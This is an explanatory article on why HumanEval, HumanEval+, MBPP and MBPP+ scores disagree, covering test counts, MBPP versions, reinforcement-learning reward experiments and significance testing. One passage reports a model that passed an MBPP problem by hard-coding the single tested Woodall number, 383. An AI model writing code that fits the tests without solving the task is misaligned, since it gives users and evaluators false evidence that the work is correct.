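# Benchmark-specific overfitting in code generation: why HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+ disagree

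## The four benchmarks and what their scores measure

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python programming problems used to measure how well language models write code. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions that check each answer with many more tests. Papers on code-writing models often report all four scores, but the scores do not always agree. A change in training can raise one score while leaving another unchanged or lowering it.

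All four benchmarks are scored the same way. The model receives a prompt describing one problem and writes a program to solve it. A script runs the program on fixed inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and compares each output with the expected one. Each comparison is a test. A program passes only if it gets every test right, and the score is the share of problems passed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution, because two programs can look different and behave identically. When they scored programs by BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

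### The problems

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand because their model, OpenAI's Codex, had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many known exercises. Each prompt consists of a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a description inside the code, usually with an example or two). The model completes the function without seeing the tests. Each problem also has a reference solution, whose outputs count as correct. The original paper gives an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted 9.6 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, but the average is 7.3 without four problems that each have over a hundred random checks. At least one problem has a single test.

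MBPP stands for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues asked crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write problems that an entry-level programmer could solve, and collected 974. Each problem has a description (typically one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (a problem could have more than one label). The standard MBPP prompt includes the three tests, which also give the function's name.

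The MBPP problem below comes from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*, the HumanEval problem from the original paper.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Return list with elements incremented by 1." | "Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists." |
| Code in the prompt | `def incr_list(l: list):` | None apart from the tests |
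| One example or test | `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` gives `[2, 3, 4]` | For the inputs `(3, 4, 5, 6)` and `(5, 7, 4, 10)`, the function `similar_elements` must return 4 and 5, in any order |
| Core of a solution | `return [i + 1 for i in l]` | `tuple(set(test_tup1) & set(test_tup2))` |

Problems within one benchmark vary widely in difficulty. Codex solved the list problem above in 90% of its attempts, but it solved another HumanEval problem, on encoding and decoding a string, in about 0.5%.

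Passing MBPP's three tests per problem is weak evidence that a program is correct. One problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of a particular integer sequence. Only one of its tests uses a real Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Outright hard-coding like this was rare. To see how often wrong programs of any kind passed, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model's programs passed the original tests on 33 of these problems, but only 29 also passed the harder tests, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

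### pass@1, pass@k and greedy decoding

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved when the model gives one program per problem. A model can give a different program on each try because it normally picks each next piece of text at random, in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable next piece. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), which tested prompt wording on HumanEval+, describes pass@1 under greedy decoding as "a single deterministic sample per problem."

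The alternative is to sample many programs per problem and average. That also allows a more general score, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing program.

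Suppose a model writes ten programs for one problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups of five, 21 of which contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average, because it amounts to putting each program back after drawing it, so the same failure can appear twice in one group. Their formula, which counts the groups as above, is unbiased. If p is the model's true chance of solving the problem, any group of k separate attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over groups doesn't change that expected value.

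The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can change even a pass@1 score. If a model passes ten, three and none of its ten sampled attempts at three problems, its pass@1 is 43.3%. Under greedy decoding, the second problem is either solved or not, so the score would be 33.3% or 66.7%, assuming the model solves the first problem and fails the third. On a real benchmark these differences partly cancel across problems, but a gap can remain. For example, Liu and colleagues measured WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 73.2% on HumanEval with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling.

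Older MBPP figures need even more care. Austin and colleagues' best result without further training, 59.6%, counts a problem as solved if any of 80 sampled programs passes. Fewer than 17% of the individual programs passed. Comparing that 59.6% with a modern pass@1 score would make early models look far better than they were.

### Two problem sets, two strengths of grading

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that automatically generates more test inputs and uses reference solutions to determine the correct outputs. HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's 164 problems and raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. MBPP+ uses a selection of MBPP's problems, with about 35 times as many tests as the original. In both, a program must pass the original tests, called base tests, and the added ones.

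| Problem set | Base tests only | Base and added tests |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's 164 problems | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
| A selection of MBPP's problems | MBPP | MBPP+ |

The four scores therefore come from two problem sets, each graded at two levels of strictness. Each base benchmark and its plus version use the same problems and grade the same programs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval+, or 145 and 125 of the 164 problems. The difference is 20 false passes, which are programs that pass the base tests but fail the added ones. A gain on both HumanEval and HumanEval+ shows that a model's new solutions pass stricter tests, but checking whether it can solve problems outside those 164 requires its MBPP and MBPP+ scores.

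Percentages also make it hard to see how few problems separate two scores. One problem is worth 0.61 percentage points on HumanEval and HumanEval+ and 0.26 on the current MBPP+, so a three-point gain on HumanEval means solving about five more problems.

### The sizes of MBPP

HumanEval always has 164 problems. MBPP comes in several sizes, and papers often leave out which one they used.

Austin and colleagues set aside 10 of the 974 MBPP tasks as worked examples for prompts, 500 for testing, 374 for training and the rest for validation. They also found ambiguous descriptions, odd function signatures and tests that did not match the text. They inspected, edited and pruned part of the set, which left 426 hand-verified tasks, though Hugging Face counts 427 in the released file. The EvalPlus team kept 399 of these for MBPP+. In April 2024 EvalPlus removed a further 21 broken tasks, leaving 378,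 and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 points as a result.

| Tasks | What they are | One task, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 974 | The whole collection | 0.10 |
| 500 | The original test portion | 0.20 |
| 427 | The hand-verified tasks | 0.23 |
| 399 | EvalPlus's selection before April 2024 | 0.25 |
| 378 | EvalPlus's selection since April 2024 | 0.26 |

Scores are regularly based on all of these except the first and third. The evaluation tool EvalScope uses the 500 tasks by default, with three worked examples in the prompt. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a study of models that repair their own code, uses another portion, the 257 test tasks within the hand-verified set. Even the version number may not show which tasks were used, since the notes to the EvalPlus leaderboard list 399 tasks for version 0.2.0, which cut MBPP+ to 378.

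Subtracting an MBPP+ score from an MBPP score gives the share of false passes only when both scores come from the same programs on the same set of tasks. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists two MBPP scores for its 7-billion-parameter base model, 76.9% and, with three worked examples in the prompt, 68.8%. The model's MBPP+ score is 62.9%. Judging by the percentages, 76.9% is 307 of 399 tasks, 62.9% is 251 of the same 399, and 68.8% is 344 of 500. Subtracting 62.9% from 76.9% gives 14.0 points, or 56 programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Subtracting it from 68.8% gives only 5.9 points. EvalPlus later removed 21 of the 399 tasks. If the model had failed all 21, the same 251 successes would be 66.4% of the remaining 378, and the gap from 68.8% would shrink to 2.4 points without any change in the model's programs.

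Subtracting an MBPP+ score from an MBPP score doesn't isolate the effect of the added tests, because the tasks differ too. The 500 MBPP tasks include the vague and faulty ones, which lower the score. On 100 tasks that Austin and colleagues tested in both original and edited form, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions. MBPP+'s cleaner tasks raise its scores and its added tests lower them, so a small difference between a 500-task MBPP score and a 378-task MBPP+ score can hide many false passes.

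### Benchmark-specific overfitting

A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Benchmark-specific overfitting is a related fault in which a gain on one benchmark does not carry over to other tests of the same skill. The skill here is writing a short Python function from a description. To detect the fault, researchers score a model on both the original benchmark and a second test of that skill, called a control benchmark, before and after the same change in training. MBPP can serve as the control for HumanEval, and vice versa.

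Leakage, the presence of a benchmark's own problems or reference solutions in the training data, is one possible cause of benchmark-specific overfitting, but either can occur without the other. A model can learn the layout of HumanEval's docstrings from training data that contains no HumanEval problems, and improve on HumanEval alone. If HumanEval and MBPP both leaked, both scores could rise together, and the benchmarks would appear to agree.

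Chance can produce the same pattern without any fault in training. Austin and colleagues examined 38 cases in which a model solved only one of a task's two versions, original or edited. In 9 of them, neither the text nor the tests had changed, so the difference came from chance variation between attempts.

Real specialisation is harder to separate from overfitting. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct, standalone functions, the form that every HumanEval problem takes, and its HumanEval score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. A model that has become better at standalone functions has learned something useful, even if it is no better at larger programs. A fresh set of standalone functions would help distinguish this from overfitting, because a specialised model would improve on those too. Austin and colleagues saw MBPP scores rise by about 10 points for most model sizes after training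 on just 374 other MBPP tasks. This was a legitimate use of training data, since it included no test tasks. But the MBPP score alone cannot show how much of the gain came from better Python and how much from familiarity with the way one group of crowdworkers phrased their tasks.

*Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (Lv, Xia and Huang, 2025) shows how these explanations compete in practice. It compares the results of training the same 6.7-billion-parameter model on two sets of synthetic exercises. ChatGPT created the OSS-Instruct set by inventing problems from snippets of open-source code, and the Evol-Instruct set by rewriting existing exercises to make them harder.

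| Training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Instruct | 65.2 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| Evol-Instruct | 67.7 | 60.4 | 71.4 | 58.1 |

Evol-Instruct leads OSS-Instruct by four of 164 problems on HumanEval but trails by one on HumanEval+, which has stricter tests. Both differences could easily be chance. Evol-Instruct trails by more on MBPP and MBPP+, about 18 and 17 tasks if, as the percentages suggest, Lv and colleagues used the 399-task version. Chance is a less plausible explanation for those gaps, but the table doesn't show whether OSS-Instruct teaches better programming or only suits MBPP better.

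### The benchmarks in 2026

The strongest models have little room left to improve on these benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted software development, calls the early benchmarks saturated, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes HumanEval+ as near its ceiling too. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) lists 97.4% for the best single model on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual extension of HumanEval, which would leave about four of the 164 problems unsolved. The best single-model score it lists for MBPP is 86.2%. Faults in the unedited MBPP tasks may put some of the remaining 14 points out of reach for any model.

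Small models still score low enough on HumanEval for a training method to show a clear effect. In the Qwen report, the base models' scores range from 28.0% at half a billion parameters to 65.9% at 32 billion. The tests also take little compute to run, and new results can be compared with years of earlier ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports all four scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, still includes HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MBPP among its tests.

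## A training experiment in which the four scores disagree

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small code-writing models separately with five different measures of success, then scored the 20 trained models on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+. Only 2 of the 20 improved on all four benchmarks. In 11, the HumanEval and MBPP scores moved in opposite directions.

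### Training and rewards

Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a script gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In their variant, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of programs for each problem, and each program's reward matters only relative to the rest of its group. This comparison replaces the critic, a second model of similar size that older methods use to estimate the expected reward (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

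Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem, and two earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful programs more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all eight programs fail, every value is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns almost nothing from that problem. This happens often on hard problems, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether rewards that don't require passing any tests would work better on them.

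The experiment used 1,438 problems from the hard part of AceCode-87k, a collection of about 87,000 Python problems. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues built the collection automatically (*ACECODER*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote exercises from OSS-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and a third collection as new questions, and proposed around 20 tests for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote a program for every question, and the researchers deleted the tests that this program failed. The remaining tests are those on which the two models agreed, so some may still be wrong.

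The five rewards all range from 0 to 1.

| Reward | How a program earns it |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if a script can extract a program from the model's answer |
| Syntax | 1 if the program is valid Python |
| Static checking | The program's score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely defects and poor style without running the code |
| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference solution, with 30% of the weight on wording and 70% on structure |
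| Execution | The share of the problem's tests that the program passes |

Only the execution reward depends on what the program does when it runs. The format, syntax and static-checking rewards are computed without the question, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can get full scores on all three.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) and Seed-Coder (8 billion), generate code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder (7 billion each), are diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Ouyang and colleagues measured pass@1 with greedy decoding on the four benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems.

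### Qwen2.5-Coder's results

The table below shows Qwen2.5-Coder's scores as the number of problems solved, with the change from the untrained model in brackets. The MBPP and MBPP+ percentages both correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 378, so the two columns cover the same tasks.

| Reward | HumanEval (of 164) | HumanEval+ (of 164) | MBPP (of 378) | MBPP+ (of 378) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
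| None (untrained) | 145 | 138 | 312 | 268 | 29.7% |
| Format | 145 (0) | 133 (−5) | 312 (0) | 266 (−2) | 29.8% |
| Syntax | 147 (+2) | 134 (−4) | 319 (+7) | 271 (+3) | 29.5% |
| Similarity | 142 (−3) | 131 (−7) | 317 (+5) | 268 (0) | 28.0% |
| Static checking | 140 (−5) | 129 (−9) | 326 (+14) | 264 (−4) | 30.0% |
| Execution | 150 (+5) | 140 (+2) | 322 (+10) | 272 (+4) | 29.1% |

Static checking caused the sharpest disagreement among the scores. It lowered HumanEval from 88.4% to 85.4% and HumanEval+ from 84.1% to 78.7%. It raised MBPP from 82.5% to 86.2%, the best MBPP result in the table, but lowered MBPP+ from 70.9% to 69.8%, the worst MBPP+ result.

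### Two kinds of disagreement

A model can improve on MBPP and get worse on HumanEval even when both are graded equally strictly. Unless chance explains the disagreement, it must come from some difference between the two problem sets, such as their subject matter or the form of their prompts.

Scores on the base and added tests can also disagree within one problem set, as when MBPP rises and MBPP+ falls. Both scores come from the same programs written for the same tasks, so differences in subject matter or prompts can't explain the disagreement. The model must have produced more programs that pass the base tests but fail the added ones.

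Static checking caused both kinds of disagreement in Qwen2.5-Coder. The model passed 14 more problems on MBPP but 5 fewer on HumanEval. Its HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores both fell, so the two problem sets moved in the same direction under stricter grading. Only the MBPP score rose, and false passes rose with it from 44 to 62.

With the execution reward, DiffuCoder's score fell from 65.2% to 59.1% on HumanEval and from 61.6% to 54.9% on HumanEval+, but rose from 70.1% to 72.0% on MBPP and from 59.0% to 62.7% on MBPP+. The disagreement is only between problem sets, since the original and plus versions of each moved in the same direction. It is larger under the plus versions' stricter tests, with a drop of 6.7 points on HumanEval+ against 6.1 on HumanEval, and a gain of 3.7 points on MBPP+ against 1.9 on MBPP.

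| Model | Reward | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder | Format | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| | Syntax | −1 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| | Similarity | −1 | −1 | +6 | +7 |
| | Static checking | +1 | +1 | +6 | −1 |
| | Execution | 0 | +2 | +4 | −1 |
| DiffuCoder | Format | −5 | −8 | +2 | +2 |
| | Syntax | −26 | −28 | −19 | −11 |
| | Similarity | +6 | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| | Static checking | +4 | −1 | +9 | +7 |
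| | Execution | −10 | −11 | +7 | +14 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | −10 | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| | Syntax | −6 | −4 | +11 | +10 |
| | Similarity | −10 | −8 | +2 | +5 |
| | Static checking | +6 | +7 | +8 | +4 |
| | Execution | −3 | −1 | +6 | +5 |

In 10 of the 11 cases where HumanEval and MBPP moved in opposite directions, HumanEval fell and MBPP rose. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ also moved in opposite directions in 11 cases, though not all the same ones, so the added tests did not make the two problem sets agree more often. A base score and its plus version moved in opposite directions less often, in 6 of the 20 trained models. Many of these score changes amount to only one or two problems, which chance could easily produce.

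### Ranking the rewards by one benchmark

A researcher who reported only one benchmark for Qwen2.5-Coder would have ranked the rewards as follows.

| Benchmark | Rewards from best to worst | Better than no training |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Execution, syntax, format, similarity, static checking | Execution, syntax |
| HumanEval+ | Execution, syntax, format, similarity, static checking | Execution |
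| MBPP | Static checking, execution, syntax, similarity, format | All except format |
| MBPP+ | Execution, syntax, similarity, format, static checking | Execution, syntax |

A researcher using only MBPP would have concluded that nearly any reward helps and recommended static checking, which came last on the other three benchmarks. HumanEval and HumanEval+ rank the rewards in the same order, but the model trained with the syntax reward scored above the untrained model on HumanEval and below it on HumanEval+.

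### The researchers' interpretation

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that no reward is best everywhere. They call static checking "a strong alternative to the execution-based reward" and report that it outperformed execution for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. It is also faster, since running tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models.

That recommendation depends heavily on HumanEval. For Seed-Coder, the two rewards never differ by more than two problems on any of the four benchmarks. For the diffusion models, static checking leads execution by 14 and 9 problems on HumanEval but by only 2 on MBPP. On MBPP+, static checking doesn't beat execution for any of the four models. The LiveCodeBench results are mixed, with static checking ahead for DiffuCoder and behind for Dream-Coder.

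Ouyang and colleagues warn that format and similarity rewards often raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. Static checking helped Qwen2.5-Coder less when the training problems were harder. In an appendix, they suggest this is because clean-looking programs are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which makes a reward for clean code a poorer guide to correctness. This could explain the losses on HumanEval and MBPP+, but not the gain of 14 problems on MBPP.

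Ouyang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder on several rewards added together. All four combinations lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score, by 11 to 29 problems, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that combining rewards consistently hurts this model. But all four also raised its MBPP+ score. With format and execution rewards together, DiffuCoder went from 107 to 78 problems on HumanEval and from 223 to 233 on MBPP+. Four further runs introduced the rewards in stages. The HumanEval score again fell and the MBPP+ score rose every time, so someone looking only at MBPP+ would have concluded that all eight schemes worked.

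### One run for each result

The appendices list a random seed of 42 for every run. The seed determines the random choices made during training, so repeating a run with a different seed would show how much a score varies when nothing else changes. Ouyang and colleagues report no such repeats.

The closest substitute is a set of extra runs on easier training problems. For DiffuCoder with the execution reward, the pattern held at all three difficulty levels.

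| Training problems | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −13 | −15 | +3 | +8 |
| Medium | −9 | −9 | +7 | +6 |
| Hard | −10 | −11 | +7 | +14 |

The directions were the same for all three sets of training problems, so they are less likely to be an accident of one run, although all three runs share a starting model and a seed. The effect of static checking in Qwen2.5-Coder was less stable. With easy, medium and hard training data, it changed the MBPP score by +22, +3 and +14 problems and the MBPP+ score by +4, −9 and −4. The direction on MBPP+ varied, but the change on MBPP was always more favourable, by 12 to 18 problems.

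The starting scores are uncertain too. Ouyang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Coder model reached 91.5% on HumanEval (150 problems) after training with the execution reward, but Zeng and colleagues list the same model at 91.5% before any such training. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) lists DiffuCoder at 72.0% on HumanEval and 75.1% on MBPP. Ouyang and colleagues measured 65.2% and 70.1% before training, and none of their DiffuCoder runs reached either of the higher figures. Different prompts or generation settings could explain the gaps. If so, some of the apparent gains may come from a model adapting to the evaluation conditions.

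Zeng and colleagues also trained that Qwen2.5-Coder model on hard AceCode-87k problems, using a different algorithm and rewarding it only when its code passed every test. The trained model solved one fewer problem on HumanEval and two fewer on HumanEval+, but five more on MBPP and one more on MBPP+. When they used a trained model to assign the rewards instead, the changes were −4, −3, +12 and +5, in the same order. In both teams' experiments, rewards based on tests helped more on MBPP than on HumanEval, but the teams' results differ on whether HumanEval scores improve at all.

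### Uneven gains from training data

Studies that change the training data instead of the reward show similar patterns. Lv and colleagues, whose comparison of OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct appeared above, mainly tested whether a well-chosen part of a dataset could replace the whole. They clustered the examples by topic and kept the hardest in each cluster. Later in 2025 the same team, with Lv's name now spelled Lyu, published a method that picks varied examples while matching the dataset's overall make-up. *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* (Lyu, Huang and Xia, 2025) used it to choose 10,000 of 92,000 examples.

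Two other studies also report all four scores. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, selected a quarter of the examples from collections of synthetic exercises. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, continued pretraining a model with about a billion parameters on code filtered or rewritten in different ways. The table gives the difference in problems solved between two choices of data. Judging by the percentages, the MBPP counts are out of 399 for Lv and colleagues and 378 for the rest.

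| Study | Comparison | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 10,000 selected examples against 10,000 random ones | +8 | +4 | +11 | +5 |
| Lv and colleagues | Selected 40% of OSS-Instruct against all of it | +5 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Lei and colleagues | Quarter selected for consistent style against all the data | +3 | 0 | +3 | −13 |
| Lei and colleagues | Their own selection against its opposite | +10 | +8 | −13 | −14 |
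| Tu and colleagues | All filters against the main filter alone | +20 | +18 | +2 | +1 |
| Tu and colleagues | Rewritten code against textbook-style exercises | +13 | +12 | −15 | −12 |

Lyu and colleagues' method is the only one in the table with a clear gain on all four benchmarks, though the gain roughly halves under the added tests. A single benchmark can be misleading, as one of the rival methods they tested shows. It selects examples purely for difficulty, judged by how little the question helps a model predict the answer. Compared with random selection, it led to only 2 fewer solved problems on HumanEval, but 45 fewer on MBPP and 58 fewer on MBPP+.

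Lv and colleagues reported that training on a selected 40% of OSS-Instruct beat training on the full dataset, averaging 66.9% across the four benchmarks compared with 66.1%. The whole improvement came from HumanEval and HumanEval+. The same selection had a similar effect on a second model, CodeLlama-Python, which solved 4 more problems on HumanEval and 6 more on HumanEval+, but 3 fewer on MBPP and 2 fewer on MBPP+.

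Lei and colleagues call the result in the third row "benchmark-specific overfitting". They selected that quarter of the data with SCAR, an existing method that favours answers in a consistent style. The model trained on it scored higher on HumanEval than one trained on all the data, but lower on MBPP+. Judging by the counts, though, the disagreement is mainly between base and added tests, because MBPP rose by as much as HumanEval did and the loss appears only under MBPP's added tests. The HumanEval gain is also only three problems.

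Their comparison of opposite selections shows the disagreement between problem sets more clearly. Lei and colleagues rate each example by how much its answer helps a model predict the question, once with a strong model and once with a weak one. Their method keeps the examples that the strong model rates highest relative to the weak model. The examples at the opposite end, which by their reasoning should be discarded, gave better results on MBPP and MBPP+ than the ones the method keeps. Training on them also solved 12 more problems on MBPP and 11 more on MBPP+ than training on the whole dataset. Lei and colleagues suggest that the two selections suit different levels of difficulty. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

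Tu and colleagues found the largest one-sided gain. Their main filter keeps Python files that contain algorithms. Adding two more filters, one to remove unsuitable files and one to remove poor code, raised the number of problems solved from 51 to 71 on HumanEval but only from 184 to 186 on MBPP.

They also compared two ways of producing synthetic training data. One rewrites existing code with better documentation and clearer structure, and the other creates textbook-style exercises with solutions. Rewriting scored higher on HumanEval and HumanEval+, and textbook exercises scored higher on MBPP and MBPP+. Tu and colleagues call rewriting stronger because it averages 45.9% over the four benchmarks, against 43.9% for textbook exercises. But the average counts each benchmark equally, and HumanEval has fewer problems, so each of its problems has 2.3 times the weight of an MBPP problem. On HumanEval+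 and MBPP+ together, the two resulting models each solved 229 of the 542 problems.

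## Sampling error and picking the best run

Most of the score changes in the reward experiment amount to fewer than ten problems, and a score can move that far by chance. A chance gain is more likely to be mistaken for a real improvement when researchers train several versions of a model and report only the best one.

### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of problems. HumanEval's 164 problems are a small sample of the short functions that Chen and colleagues could have written, and a different 164 would suit some models better and others worse. Prediction noise comes from the model writing different programs on different attempts. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, it is as likely to fail as to pass on any single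 attempt.

The two add up exactly. Let u be a model's chance of solving a particular problem, and p the average of u over all problems. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of u across problems + average of u(1 − u).

The left side is the total variance of a single result. On the right, the first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. In the earlier example, the model passes ten, three and none of its ten attempts at three problems, so its chances of passing are 1, 0.3 and 0, with an average of 0.433. The total variance is 0.246, of which 0.176 is data noise from the differences between problems and 0.070 is prediction noise from the one problem whose outcome is uncertain.

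Greedy decoding makes a model write the same program every time, but Wang points out that this removes prediction noise only for exactly the same model. A few more training steps or a change in the prompt's layout can change whether the model solves a borderline problem. He measured the effect of randomness on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short Python programs do. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) and smaller at a low one, but the total noise stayed about the same.

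Someone who cares only about the exact problems in a test can ignore data noise, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. A claim that a model has become better at programming also covers problems outside the test, so anyone making it has to account for both kinds of noise.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it would have without chance. Each problem contributes 1 or 0 to the total, with variance p(1 − p). For N independent problems, the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/N, so

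standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table shows this range for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder model from the reward experiment.

| Benchmark | Score | Standard error, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 2.5 | 83.5–93.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 2.9 | 78.6–89.7% |
| MBPP | 82.5% | 2.0 | 78.7–86.4% |
| MBPP+ | 70.9% | 2.3 | 66.3–75.5% |

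MBPP+ has more than twice as many problems as HumanEval, but its standard error is only slightly smaller because its scores are closer to 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. All 20 scores of the five trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder fall inside these ranges, including those that led to such different rankings of the rewards.

A comparison of two models involves two uncertain scores. If the scores were independent, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be about √2 times that of one score. For Qwen2.5-Coder before and after training with the execution reward, that standard error would be 3.3 points on HumanEval, so the gap would have to be at least 6.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. The actual gap was 3.0 points. Wang notes that Meta's Llama 3 report gives 95% margins of around 7 points for each HumanEval score, and that many of the report's comparisons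 are too close to be significant by this method.

### The paired test and its floor

Both models answered the same problems, so treating their scores as independent discards information. A hard problem tends to lower both scores, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models problem by problem.

The usual choice here is the exact McNemar test, also known as the sign test. It sets aside the problems that both models solve and the ones that neither solves. That leaves the problems whose outcome changed, either a gain (only the new model solves it) or a loss (only the old one does). If the models are equally good, each changed problem is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. With n changed problems, of which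 the smaller group contains m,

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ.

The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

If a model solves five more problems than before, the strongest evidence would be five gains and no losses, which gives p = 2/32, or 0.0625. Each loss needs another gain to keep the net change at five, and this weakens the evidence. Eight gains and three losses, for example, give p = 0.23. A net change of five therefore cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. Six gains and no losses give p = 2/64, or 0.031, so six is the smallest net change that can be significant. Six problems are 3.7 points on HumanEval and HumanEval+, and 1.6 points on the 378-task versions of MBPP and MBPP+.

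A larger net change can remain significant despite some losses. The table shows the largest number of problems that can change outcome, counting both gains and losses, with the result still significant.

| Net change | Most problems that may change | Gains and losses in that case (for an improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 and 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 8 and 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 and 2 |
| 9 | 17 | 13 and 4 |
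| 10 | 20 | 15 and 5 |
| 14 | 44 | 29 and 15 |

Two variants of the test need fewer unopposed gains to reach significance. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, halves the p-value, so five unopposed gains would be significant. It suits a researcher who decided in advance to disregard declines, but a study of disagreement between benchmarks has to account for them. The other variant replaces the exact sum with a normal approximation, which divides the net change by the square root of the number of changed problems and treats a result above 1.96 as significant. Wang shows that this nearly matches the exact test when many problems change. When few change, it can label a result significant that the exact test would not. Four unopposed gains give 4/√4 = 2.0, which would pass, although the exact p-value is 0.125.

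Gains of about this size are common in published work. According to *Lecture 07* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by Wang, many papers report improvements of 2 to 10 points on HumanEval. The notes describe a gain of 2.5 points as not significant. That is a net gain of four problems, which is below the minimum for significance regardless of how many problems were gained and lost.

### Two changes from the reward experiment

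When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with the execution reward, its HumanEval score rose from 145 to 150 problems, one problem short of the smallest gain that could be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is between 0.0625, if the trained model solved five new problems and lost none, and about 0.49, if it solved all 19 problems that the untrained model had failed but lost 14 others.

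Static checking lowered the same model's HumanEval+ score from 138 to 129 problems. A net loss of nine can be significant at the 0.05 level, but only if at most 17 problems changed outcome: p is 0.049 with 13 losses and 4 gains, and 0.064 with 14 losses and 5 gains. Lists of the problems solved with and without static checking would show whether the loss is significant, but the two scores give only the net change.

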